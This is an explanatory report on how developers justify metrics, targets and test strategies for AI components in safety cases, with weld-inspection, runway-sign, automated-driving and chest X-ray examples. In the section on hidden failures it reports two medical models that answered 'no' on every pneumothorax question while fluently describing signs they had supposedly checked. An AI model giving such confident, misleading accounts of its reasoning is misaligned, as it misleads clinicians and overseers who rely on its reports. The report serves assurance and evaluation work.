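# Justifying performance metrics, optimisation metrics and test strategies for AI systems in regulated safety assessments

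## What a safety assessor asks of an AI system's metrics and tests

In industries such as nuclear power, aviation and medicine, a company that wants to use a new system where its failure could hurt people must first show that the risk is acceptable. An assessor (a regulator, a certification body or an independent reviewer) then examines the company's evidence. When the system contains an AI model, much of that evidence consists of test scores. Every score depends on the developer's decisions about what to measure, what the training should improve and which cases to test, and the assessor can ask the developer to justify each decision.

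In an invented example, a developer has built a system that detects defects in weld radiographs, the X-ray films that show the inside of a weld. The system reads every film. A qualified radiographer then reads the films it flags and a small sample of those it clears. The other cleared welds go into service without that second reading. The developer reports 99.2% accuracy. The assessor asks what can be inferred from that figure about dangerous defects entering service.

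An assessor can learn very little from an accuracy figure alone. If a weld-defect detector is 99.2% accurate, it gives eight wrong verdicts in every thousand films, and accuracy counts all wrong verdicts alike. The eight could be sound welds that went to the radiographer for a needless second look, or cracked welds that went into a pipe. The assessor also can't tell from the figure where the films came from, how many of them showed defects, or how many earlier versions of the detector the developer had tried on the same films.

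A real proposal closely resembles this example. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, describes a trial in which ONR discussed possible uses of AI with the companies considering them. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station brought a weld-inspection proposal. One AI component would sort radiographs into "cleared" and "with defects", a second would sort the defects into acceptable and actionable, and a radiographer would check only a sample of the decisions. The main hazard is a leak of radioactive material. The companies aimed for a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects, at 95% confidence, which is the industry's current standard for this work. ONR did not approve anything in the trial, and the report carries no formal regulatory position.

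### The safety case and who judges it

The assessor reads a safety case. *Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guide for inspectors, defines this as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. Inspectors expect to be able to trace claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is an assertion, such as "the detector finds enough of the dangerous defects". Evidence is the body of facts, such as a table of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. An accuracy figure alone lacks this reasoning, so someone still has to explain why that score, on those films, supports that claim.

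The dutyholder, the organisation with the legal duty for safety, owns the safety case, even if a contractor built the AI system and produced most of the technical evidence. A plant operator who buys the weld detector therefore has to understand its test results well enough to answer for them. ONR also expects the dutyholder to set out the case's weak points and uncertainties, and to disclose any use of AI in writing it. ONR's specialist inspectors then assess the case against the regulator's published Safety Assessment Principles.

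For the weld proposal, the trial participants drafted a mock case around three claims: the requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them initially, and it will continue to meet them. A test score directly addresses only the second claim, and is useful for that only if the first claim holds.

How much the developer has to explain depends on the style of regulation. Prescriptive law specifies what a company must do. For example, a prescriptive rule for weld detectors might set the metric, the number of test films and the pass mark, and the developer would comply with it. Goal-setting law specifies what the company must achieve but leaves the method open, so the developer must choose these itself and justify its choices. UK nuclear safety law is largely goal-setting.

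ONR argues that goal-setting accommodates new technology better than rules that take years to mature. ONR is judging its own regime, but its reasoning is plausible. The drawback is that inspectors usually judge a goal-setting duty against established good practice, and ONR accepts that good practice for AI in nuclear plants is still emerging. The Institution of Engineering and Technology describes the same gap in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). It says the methods that produce an AI algorithm differ so much from those in conventional safety standards that developers will need alternative safety arguments.

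### How developers train, tune and test a supervised model

The weld detector is a supervised model, so it learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Radiographers first mark each film in a large collection as showing a dangerous defect or not. Defective films are scarce because good manufacturing produces few bad welds, so the developer may have to borrow films from other applications or make synthetic ones. The developer then divides the collection into training, validation and test sets.

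The next step is to train the model, a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns a film into a score *s* between 0 and 1. A loss function converts the gap between the score and the label into a penalty. One common choice, cross-entropy, gives a penalty of −ln(*s*) for a film with a defect and −ln(1−*s*) for a film without one. A defective weld that scores 0.9 therefore gets a penalty of about 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 gets about 2.30. An algorithm called gradient descent changes the weights in small steps to lower the average penalty over the training films, without anyone defining a crack for the model.

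Training can go wrong in ways that the loss does not reveal. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for ONR, gives a medical example. An algorithm meant to find anomalies in X-ray images could learn to detect a hospital's name in the picture if most of the positive examples come from that hospital. A weld detector could similarly learn to detect a site marker on the film. This is called overfitting. The model fits the training data, including its accidental patterns, so closely that it does badly on films it has not seen.

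Developers use the validation set partly to catch this. They usually train several models with different network sizes and training settings, score each one on the validation films, and keep the best.

The surviving version still produces scores, but the plant needs to know which films to flag as defective. The developer sets a decision threshold, say 0.5, and the detector flags every film that scores above it. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would catch more defects but raise more false alarms. The setting that fixes this balance is called the operating point. Adelard finds little evidence that confidence values match the probability of being right, so a score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance of a defect. It advises against relying on these values in operation.

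Finally the developer freezes the weights and the threshold and runs the test films. "Positive" here means that the detector flagged the film. Each film then falls into one of four groups:

- true positive: the weld has a dangerous defect and the detector flags it;
- false negative: the weld has a dangerous defect and the detector clears it;
- false positive: the weld has no dangerous defect and the detector flags it;
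- true negative: the weld has no dangerous defect and the detector clears it.

Accuracy is the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the number of films. False positives cause rework and take up the radiographer's time, but false negatives can lead to a leak.

### Five terms, and a number that can fill two roles

Developers and assessors can misunderstand each other when a word such as "performance" has several meanings. The table separates these meanings for the invented detector. The detector's acceptance threshold follows the target in the real weld proposal.

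| Term | Meaning | The invented detector's version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety property | What must hold of the whole system in use for its risk to be acceptable | No dangerous defect enters service undetected |
| Performance metric | A quantity that the developer computes from test results and offers as evidence | The share of dangerous defects in the test set that the detector flags |
| Acceptance threshold | The value, fixed before testing, that the performance metric must reach | At least 90%, at 95% confidence |
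| Optimisation metric | A quantity that training, tuning or model selection tries to improve | Cross-entropy loss during training; accuracy on the validation set when choosing between versions |
| Test strategy | The plan for which cases to test, where they come from, how many there are and who may see them beforehand | Which sites, weld types and defect types; how many films of each; who holds the films until the final run |

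Requiring 95% confidence makes the threshold stricter than it may look. The developer must test enough defective welds, and the detector must find enough of them, that a detector with a true detection rate below 90% would pass no more than one time in twenty. Even so, a detector that barely passes may miss one dangerous defect in ten, while the safety property allows none through, so other safeguards have to protect against the defects it misses. The companies in ONR's trial relied on defence in depth, in which several independent layers of protection would all have to fail before anyone came to harm.

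The test strategy matters just as much, because it determines what can be concluded from a metric. In the real weld proposal, the developers trained and tested the models on images of each defect type and put no normal images in either set. Such a test can measure how the models handle defects, but not how often they would raise a false alarm on a sound weld, even though most welds are sound on most days.

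The easiest of these distinctions to lose is the one between the optimisation metric and the performance metric, since the same number can serve as both. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the detector, and suppose that every one of them would in truth find 90% of dangerous defects. The developer scores each version on 100 defective validation films. Luck scatters the scores by about three percentage points either way. If the versions' errors are independent of each other, the best of the 20 will score about 95% on average, although none of them is better than 90%. As a way of choosing a version this does no harm. As evidence for the safety case the 95% is inflated, because the developer picked that version for its high score. On 100 fresh defective films the same version would average 90%. (Versions that share training data tend to make the same mistakes, which shrinks the effect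 without abolishing it.)

A separate test set no longer solves this problem if the developer adjusts the model after a disappointing test result and tests the next version on the same films. The test set has then become a second validation set. Adelard warns that the repeated revisions involved in AI development create this risk of overfitting to the test cases. The assessor of the weld detector therefore has good reason to ask how many times anyone ran the test films before getting the 99.2% result, and what changed between runs.

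Even a secret test set can share the flaws of the training data, because developers often make it by splitting off part of the same collection. If every defective film in that collection carries one site's marker, the test films carry it too, and a detector that has learned to recognise the marker will pass. Adelard judges that such a test can show that the model fits the data, but not that it will behave as intended in use.

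### Why conventional software assurance does not settle the matter

Nuclear plants already use a good deal of software, and regulators have established ways of accepting it. In the UK, the justification has two legs. One demonstrates excellence in production, from the first specification to the commissioned system, and the other consists of independent checks on the finished product. Adelard expects AI systems to follow the same two-legged approach, but finds problems with both legs.

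The first difficulty is that conventional assurance assumes a complete specification of what the software should do with any input, and nobody can write one for the detector. If someone could write rules that gave the right verdict for every possible film, an ordinary program could apply them and there would be no need for AI. The written requirement is only as specific as "find dangerous defects", and the labelled films supply the detail. The training data is therefore in effect the specification, including any mistakes and gaps it contains.

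No one can trace a neural network's behaviour back to its design. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it, find the fault behind a wrong output and fix it. A neural network has no line of code for detecting porosity, so correcting one kind of missed defect means changing the data or the algorithm and training again. Retraining can change the detector's output for any film, including those it used to get right. According to Adelard, even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model. Almost any change therefore requires a complete new round of tests.

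Testing would matter less if a few tests were enough, as they often are for conventional software. If a program must trip a pump above 150 bar, engineers test just below, at and just above 150, and rely on their knowledge of the code for the values in between. Adelard points out that this reasoning requires identifiable boundaries and predictable behaviour between them. An AI model may have neither, and some have failed far from any expected edge case. The developer cannot test every input either. The number of possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades is more than two million digits long. Nearly all of these images are noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. A person must also label each test film.

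The detector's failures are systematic in principle, since the same film always gets the same result. But nobody can predict which films it will get wrong, so Adelard recommends treating the failures as random. A test score then estimates the failure rate, and the estimate applies at the plant only if the test films resemble the films the plant will produce.

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot at present reach the reliability of conventional software, and that the obstacles are effectively insurmountable for all but the simplest applications. It bases this on reasoning about how the technology works, not on measured failure rates, and does not specify how simple an application must be to qualify as an exception. The weld detector is a fairly favourable case because it does one task and stops learning before it enters service. ONR considers such narrow models less onerous to validate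 than general-purpose ones, partly because a person can check the answer against the radiograph. Its trial found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging, but checking one film is much easier than establishing how often the detector errs over many thousands, and the detector was meant to spare people from checking them all.

Adelard allows for AI on nuclear sites, but rests the safety justification on the wider system, which has to tolerate the component's errors or catch them in time, and on a comparison of the risks that the AI removes with those it adds. The component still needs requirements of its own, but they cannot be absolute, because any AI component will fail a requirement that something "always" or "never" happens. A verifiable requirement specifies the range of inputs on which the component must work and the acceptable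 level of performance on them. That level might be higher for large defects than for small ones, and stricter for missed defects than for false alarms. "No dangerous defect enters service undetected" is a sound requirement for the plant, but no test could show that the detector meets it as written.

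## From a hazard to a measurable safety requirement

An engineer derives a testable requirement for an AI component by identifying a hazard, deciding how often it can be tolerated across the whole plant, and working out how much of that frequency the component may contribute. This requirement determines which metric to report and what value it must reach. The developer can then justify the metric by naming the hazard that would become too frequent if the score fell short.

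The table applies these steps to the invented weld detector and adds one safeguard. An inspector examines every weld again before the pipework enters service, and this final check misses 10% of the dangerous defects that reach it.

| Step | The invented weld detector |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A weld with a dangerous defect enters service and later leaks |
| Tolerable frequency | 1 weld in 10,000 enters service with a dangerous defect |
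| Share for the AI component | The final check stops nine defects in ten, so the detector may let through 1 weld in 1,000 |
| Component requirement | 1% of welds have a dangerous defect, so the detector may miss at most 10% of those defects |
| Metric | The share of dangerous defects in the test set that the detector flags |
| Target | At least 90%, at 95% confidence |

In the real weld proposal, the 90% target came from the industry's current standard. In this example, it follows from the other figures, since 1% × 10% × 10% is 1 in 10,000. An assessor can therefore challenge each figure separately, for example by asking where the 1% defect rate comes from. If the plant could tolerate only 1 defective weld in 100,000, the detector would have to find 99% of dangerous defects.

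### Deriving a target for a runway sign detector

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) carries out such a derivation for an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera on the taxiing aircraft sends images to a neural network, which outputs for each image whether it has detected a No Entry sign. A simple program then checks 12 consecutive outputs. If enough of them are positive, it confirms the sign and the crew gets an alert. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

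The hazard is that the aircraft enters a prohibited area because a distracted crew got no warning. Pilots look out for the signs anyway, so the alert is an extra layer of protection. The safety assessment therefore classes a failure of the alert as "minor", meaning a slight loss of safety margin or a slightly higher workload. Aviation guidance allows up to 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) minor failures per flight hour.

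Only part of this allowance goes to the AI component, because the alert can also fail in other ways, such as a hardware fault. A fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to the failures that could cause it, divides the allowance between them. The component's share for missed signs is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With an average flight of four hours, that is a tenth of the alert's whole allowance. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. (Pai still expresses this per flight, but after the halving it is in effect a limit for one encounter with one sign.)

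The time available determines the number of images. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and needs about 20 metres more to stop. If the sign comes into range at 85 metres, this leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to detect it. At roughly ten images per second, that is enough time for 12 images.

Pai then needs a rule for confirming a sign and a limit on the network's errors that together satisfy the 2 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and that each image is an independent trial. If the program confirms a sign after at least 6 detections in 12 images, it fails when there are 7 or more misses. The probability of that is the binomial sum

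P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The network must therefore detect the sign in at least 90% of the test images that show one. This share is called recall, and the next section compares it with other metrics. Pai also limits the misses within each set of 12 images to 18.7%, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation. A network with a miss rate of exactly 10% would exceed that limit in about one encounter in nine, so it works better as a warning level than as a pass mark.

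The target depends on the formula. Pai adapted the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). According to Pai, that paper used the Poisson distribution instead and accepted a miss rate of up to 19% with 5 detections needed. By the binomial formula, a network with that miss rate would fail to confirm about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

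Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware, and control software errors through the rigour of the development process. Pai instead treats the network's failures as random, as Adelard does. The failure probability is then the total probability of the images that the network gets wrong, so calculating it requires knowing how often each kind of image occurs.

Pai's other assumptions, which favour the network, are that the camera works, no data gets corrupted, and nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. The derivation covers only encounters in which a sign is present, so it leaves out false alarms. Pai acknowledges that this omission makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

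### From single images to whole encounters

The most important assumption is that the network's errors are independent from one image to the next. Suppose a detector misses an object in 10% of images, and an encounter lasts for ten images. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the object every time is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If the errors always coincide, so that the detector misses an object in either every image or none, the chance is 10%. Both detectors would have the same recall on a test set of single images.

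Reality lies between these extremes. Suppose that 1% of objects are so dirty or so badly lit that the detector misses them in every image, and that its errors on all the others are independent. The detector can still have an average miss rate of 10% per image, but it misses 1% of objects completely, and the other 99% add almost nothing to that figure. The chance of missing a whole encounter is therefore roughly the share of objects that the detector persistently fails to see, and the average miss rate per image is a poor measure of this share. In the runway example, one persistently invisible sign in 5,000 would use up the component's whole allowance.

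There is good reason to expect persistent misses. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detections correlate over time because they depend mostly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as dirt on a sign. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) examined pedestrian detections in video and found that up to 18% of the people had no correct detection in any frame. When the 10% of detections with the lowest confidence were removed, the figure rose to 55%. Detectors have improved since 2017, so these percentages are out of date, but a better network still receives nearly the same image from one frame to the next.

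Pai accepts that the 12 images are not independent, but argues that the binomial formula serves only to set the requirements, and that the developer must then verify the component on realistic, correlated images. This is reasonable, but Pai also argues that random errors are the tolerable worst case, so any network that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective too. The requirement on single images does not guarantee this. A network that always misses the same 10% of signs meets that requirement, yet fails 500 times as often as the objective allows. Pai's list also includes a separate requirement on the whole encounter, which would catch such a network.

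A developer who wants to claim a figure between 10% and 1 in 10 billion has to test whole encounters. Medical researchers already do this for software that detects polyps, small growths in the bowel, during colonoscopy. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* reports that two systems detected polyps in 86.4% and 87.1% of the frames that showed one. A polyp counted as found if the system detected it in more than a fifth of its frames, and both systems found all 80. If each system had detected a polyp either in all of its frames or in none, it would have missed about ten polyps, so the result rules out complete dependence between frames. It doesn't show independence, because a system that misses 3% of polyps still has about a 9% chance of finding all 80.

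The number of frames can make such evidence look stronger than it is. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* used 129,705 frames containing polyps, but they showed only 93 different polyps, so the sample size for a claim about missed polyps is 93. Pai estimates that a runway sign detector needs at least 26,393 independent samples. A developer could not meet that requirement by filming a few hundred signs for a minute each, because frames of the same sign are not independent.

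The miss rate also depends on the rule for confirming a detection. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes a 2022 study by Brand and colleagues, in which a commercial system detected polyps in 47.73% of frames but found all 118 polyps at least once. When the researchers required detections in more than three frames, to suppress brief false alarms, the system missed some polyps, especially flat ones. Flatness is an example of a lasting feature that makes errors coincide across frames.

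Developers can also divide encounters by the conditions that cause misses. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) does this for an automated car approaching a stopped car. The automated car's software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Five more missed frames can then interrupt braking long enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames in an approach of at most 55. If errors are independent, the binomial formula gives a probability of that many misses of about 1 in 90,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 for crowded ones.

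Crowded scenes account for almost nine-tenths of the risk in that calculation, although the detector performed slightly better in them, missing the car ahead in 4.5% of crowded frames and 5.2% of ordinary ones. The test set had only 67 crowded frames, so Salay and colleagues added a large margin for sampling error, which raised the miss rate used in the calculation from 4.5% to 11.0%. They also note that misses in different frames can be treated as independent for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car in every later frame.

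The timing of missed detections affects safety even when their number stays the same. In simulations from *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a collision if each gap between detections was short enough. Above a detection rate of about 75%, further improvement no longer reduced collisions. For a car that follows another, the longest gap may therefore be a better safety metric than the average detection rate.

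### When the final check misses the same welds

The same problem arises between successive safeguards. Suppose the hypothetical weld detector misses 5% of dangerous defects, half of what the derivation allows, and the radiographer recognises every dangerous defect it flags. If one weld in 100 has a dangerous defect and the final check misses 10% of the defects that the detector missed, then 5 welds in 100,000 enter service with a dangerous defect, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

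This multiplication is valid only if the inspector is as likely to find a defect that the detector missed as any other defect. If the inspector misses every defect that the detector missed, the final check adds nothing and the rate is 5 in 10,000, five times the limit. Separate tests of the detector and the inspector cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both the detector misses 5% of defects and the inspector misses 10%.

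The safety case needs the inspector's miss rate on defects that the detector missed. In this example, the plant stays within its limit as long as this rate is no higher than 20%. To measure it, the developer could collect defective welds that the detector had cleared, mix them with other welds, and have inspectors examine them all without knowing the detector's results. This takes many defective welds, because a detector with a 5% miss rate would miss only about 100 of 2,000. The test may also underestimate the inspectors' miss rate, since an inspector who knows that the detector has cleared a weld may examine it less carefully.

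Since defective welds are scarce, the developer will probably also have to argue from the causes of shared misses. A tight crack at an angle to the X-ray beam leaves hardly any trace on the film, so the detector and an inspector reading the same film will both tend to miss it. An ultrasonic examination doesn't use the film, so it removes this cause. It may leave others, such as a weld that is awkward to reach with any instrument. This kind of argument can make a low figure for shared misses plausible, but the developer still needs some measurements to estimate it.

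### How road-vehicle developers refine requirements

Developers of automated cars can take the tolerable frequency from human driving. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, start from the estimate that a human driver has a severe accident once in every 100,000 hours. They aim for an automated car to be at least ten times better, with no more than one collision in a million hours. To find the collision rate, they multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error leads to a collision. They do this separately for missed hazards and false alarms, then add the results. For German motorways, they conclude that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵.

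The multiplication also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Low sun is a counterexample, because it can both blind a camera and make the driver in front brake suddenly.

Units need care in these derivations. Salay and colleagues derive an upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame for crashes into a stopped car. At their rate of ten frames per second, there are 36,000 frames in an hour, so the bound allows about one crash every 126 hours. The bound is deliberately pessimistic, since they assume a stopped car at every junction and a crash after any 14 misses, but it is still far above one crash in a million hours.

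ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, applies it to a network that recognises traffic signs. The derivation begins with the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineers then consider how many stop signs it will meet, how many frames show each one, how many detections the decision software needs, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably on a bad road. This leads to three requirements on the AI component:

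- it detects a stop sign on the vehicle's path, in the right place, in 95% of frames within 80 metres;
- where there is no stop sign, it reports none in more than 99% of frames;
- it places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins gives neither the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles nor the calculation that leads to 95%, so the example shows only the form of the argument. The second requirement also relies heavily on the software that combines the frames. With a false detection in 1% of frames, a camera that takes ten frames per second could report a non-existent stop sign every ten seconds. The car can drive normally only if the decision software ignores these isolated reports.

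The engineers next translate the three requirements into a metric that suits a neural network, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and position accuracy into a single score. They require a score of at least 0.90. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a good result on one component can offset a poor result on another, whereas each original requirement must be met separately. Hawkins recognises that the developer must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three requirements, for instance by converting errors in the image into metres on the road. Reporting three separate metrics alongside the combined score would be simpler to justify.

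A further requirement specifies the conditions in which the score must hold, as ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These conditions determine what data the developer collects. In the example, too few images showed heavy rain, so the engineers added synthetic ones. When they tested the chosen network, its score stayed above 0.90 only up to a certain density of artificial haze. After a result like this, the engineers may renegotiate the original requirement, for example by allowing the vehicle to operate only in lighter fog. This is legitimate as long as the vehicle can recognise when the fog is too dense and the safety case covers what it does then.

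### Tasks without a complete specification

All these derivations limit how often the component may be wrong. They do not define the correct output for every case, and for many AI tasks no one can write that definition. A No Entry sign has a standard design, so it is usually clear whether the network should have seen it. Radiographers may disagree about whether a faint line on a film is a dangerous crack, and then the measured miss rate depends on whose opinion goes into the labels. For a less well-defined task, such as summarising an incident report, the developer would first have to decide what counts as an error.

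The derivation can still work when the output is a number instead of a yes or no. For such systems, *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis carried out with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes the exceedance rate, which is the share of outputs that go beyond a set threshold. A safety engineer can then treat each exceedance as a failure, provided someone can justify the threshold. Even with clear definitions, how much evidence is enough remains an open question. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists the kinds of evidence that NASA researchers consider necessary for learned components in aircraft, but does not say how much would be sufficient.

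The usual response is to make the system depend less on the component. Pai's target of 90% per image is modest because the pilots are the main safeguard and the alert only supplements them. The braking system has a single processing chain, so any failure in it defeats the whole function. Pai points out that redundant or diverse channels would allow less demanding targets. Other techniques can help, but a review of certification methods cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that formal proofs, monitoring in operation and restrictions on the architecture each meet only some of the objectives.

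This reply is sound, but applying it can be expensive. Suppose the plant in the weld example added a second inspection that also missed 10% of defects, independently of the first. The two inspections would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000 even if the detector missed every defect, so the safety case would no longer need a specification for the detector. But the plant would be paying people to examine every weld twice, when the detector was meant to save them work.

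Extra safeguards also again raise the question of whether failures are independent. The pilots and the camera look at the same sign through the same fog. If the pilots tend to miss the signs that the camera misses, the alert will often fail when they need it, and the assessor has reason to doubt that the failure is minor.

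## What performance metrics measure and what they hide

A performance metric reduces a detector's results on thousands of films to one number, so two detectors that fail in very different ways can get similar scores. The hazard analysis of the invented weld detector called for one metric, the share of dangerous defects it flags. Developers often report other metrics, and on some of these the more dangerous of two detectors gets the better score.

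### Five metrics from four counts

Suppose the developer tests two versions of the detector, model A and model B, on the same 10,000 welds, of which 100 have a dangerous defect.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (true positives, TP) | 70 | 95 |
| Defects missed (false negatives, FN) | 30 | 5 |
| False alarms (false positives, FP) | 50 | 400 |
| Sound welds cleared (true negatives, TN) | 9,850 | 9,500 |

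The most common metrics are ratios of these four counts.

| Metric | Formula | Model A | Model B | A question it answers | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all welds | 99.2% | 95.95% | How often is a verdict right? | Are the wrong verdicts missed defects or false alarms? |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 70% | 95% | What share of dangerous defects does the detector find? | How many sound welds does it flag? |
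| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99.5% | 96.0% | What share of sound welds does it clear? | How many defects does it miss? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 58.3% | 19.2% | How likely is a flagged weld to be defective? | How many defects are among the cleared welds? |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.64 | 0.32 | Are precision and sensitivity both high? | If the score is low, which of them is to blame? |

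Model A scores higher on everything except sensitivity, yet it misses six times as many defects. Its accuracy is the 99.2% that the developer first reported to the assessor. If the plant's final check stops nine in ten of the missed defects from either model, A lets through 3 defective welds in 10,000, three times the plant's limit, and B lets through 1 in 20,000. (Even B has not quite met the target of 90% at 95% confidence. A detector with a true detection rate of 90% would find at least 95 defects in 100 about 6% of the time, and the target allows 5%.)

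Accuracy is misleading here because sound welds outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. A program that labelled every weld sound would be 99% accurate, which is better than model B. F1 avoids this problem because its formula leaves out true negatives. But F1 still counts every false alarm, and B's 400 false alarms lower its score more than the 25 extra defects it finds raise it.

The ranking also depends on the share of defective welds the developer puts in the test set. Suppose half the test welds were defective and each model kept the same sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy would then be 84.7% for A and 95.5% for B, and F1 would be 0.82 for A and 0.95 for B. B's precision would rise from 19% to 96%. An assessor who sees accuracy, precision or F1 therefore needs to know the share of defective welds in the test set and at the plant. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on this share,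 because sensitivity is calculated only from defective welds and specificity only from sound ones.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) reports a similar reversal in an audit of five freely available medical AI models. The audit used 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, covering seven conditions, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. MedGemma was the most accurate overall, at 69.8%, ahead of Lingshu at 62.0%. But Lingshu found 67% of the 432 cases of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill within hours if untreated, while MedGemma found only 38%. On another set of films, where radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, Lingshu again found far more, but it raised false alarms on 25% of the negative films, compared with 5% for MedGemma.

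Two other models in the audit, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, missed every pneumothorax because they answered "no" every time they were asked about it, often with a fluent description of the sign they had supposedly looked for. Kale and Bajwa present this as a failure that average accuracy hides. That is only partly fair, because the models' overall accuracies of 53.4% and 51.8% were barely better than guessing and should have deterred anyone from using them. The comparison of MedGemma with Lingshu is better evidence for their point.

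### Metrics that use the detector's scores

Models A and B could be the same network with two different decision thresholds. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC or AUC) describes a network at all thresholds together. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of sound welds that the detector flags, with one point for each threshold. The area beneath it has a simple interpretation:

AUROC = P(a random defective film scores higher than a random sound film),

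where a tie counts as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The metric can tell an assessor whether the network generally ranks defective films above sound ones. It cannot tell them how many defects the detector will miss at the threshold the plant uses. MedGemma, for example, had an AUROC of 0.80 on pneumothorax, although its actual answers identified only 38% of the cases.

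A network can also have a high AUROC and still be unable to detect one type of defect. Suppose it scores 90 of the 100 defects above every sound weld, but the other 10 are tight cracks that it cannot distinguish from sound metal. The AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. To find 95 defects, the developer would have to lower the threshold until the detector caught half the cracks, and it would then also flag half of all sound welds.

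Calibration is a different property: how closely the scores match the real chance of a defect, which Adelard warned against taking for granted. To measure this, the developer sorts the films into groups, or bins, by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of defective films in it. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share defectiveᵦ − average scoreᵦ|,

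where *n*ᵦ is the number of films in bin *b* and *N* is the total. This helps an assessor decide whether a radiographer may read a score as a probability. It does not show whether the detector finds defects. If 1% of welds are defective, a network that gives every film a score of 0.01 has a calibration error of zero and is useless.

A model can also rank cases acceptably while giving poor probabilities. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Two of them, MedCLIP and CheXzero, ranked the films acceptably but gave every one a pneumothorax probability of about 0.5, which is almost meaningless to a doctor looking at one patient. In the audit by Kale and Bajwa, Qwen2.5-VL's average confidence in its answers about pneumothorax was 97.6%, but only 50% of them were right, which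 gives a calibration error of 0.476.

When defects are rare, the average calibration error can hide poor calibration on the films where someone would most want to rely on the score. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 weld films have an average score of 0.7, but only 40% of them are defective. This gap of 0.3 affects 2% of the films, so it adds only 0.006 to the calibration error.

### Metrics for locating a defect

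Some detectors also draw a box around each defect. Intersection-over-union (IoU) measures how well the predicted box matches the one a radiographer drew:

IoU = area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers.

An IoU of 1 means that the boxes coincide. Developers commonly count a defect as found if the IoU is at least 0.5. This threshold is stricter for small defects than for large ones. If the predicted box has the right size but sits 2 mm to one side, the IoU is 0.82 for a defect 20 mm square and 0.33 for one 4 mm square. Only the larger defect counts as found, although both boxes would direct a radiographer to the right place.

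IoU can show whether the detector has located a defect closely enough for a given purpose, but not whether an error in the size is on the dangerous side. A box that makes a 20 mm crack look 10 mm long has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box that makes it look 40 mm long. If the plant decides on repairs by crack length, the first error could leave a bad weld in service and the second would cause an unnecessary repair.

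Mean average precision (mAP) builds on IoU. For each type of defect, the developer ranks the predicted boxes from most to least confident. A box counts as a true positive if it matches a defect that no higher-ranked box has matched, and as a false positive otherwise. Precision and recall, recalculated after each box in the ranking, form a curve, and the area under it is the average precision. The mAP is the mean of this value over all defect types. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU limits. mAP summarises how well the detector finds and locates defects, which is useful for comparing networks.

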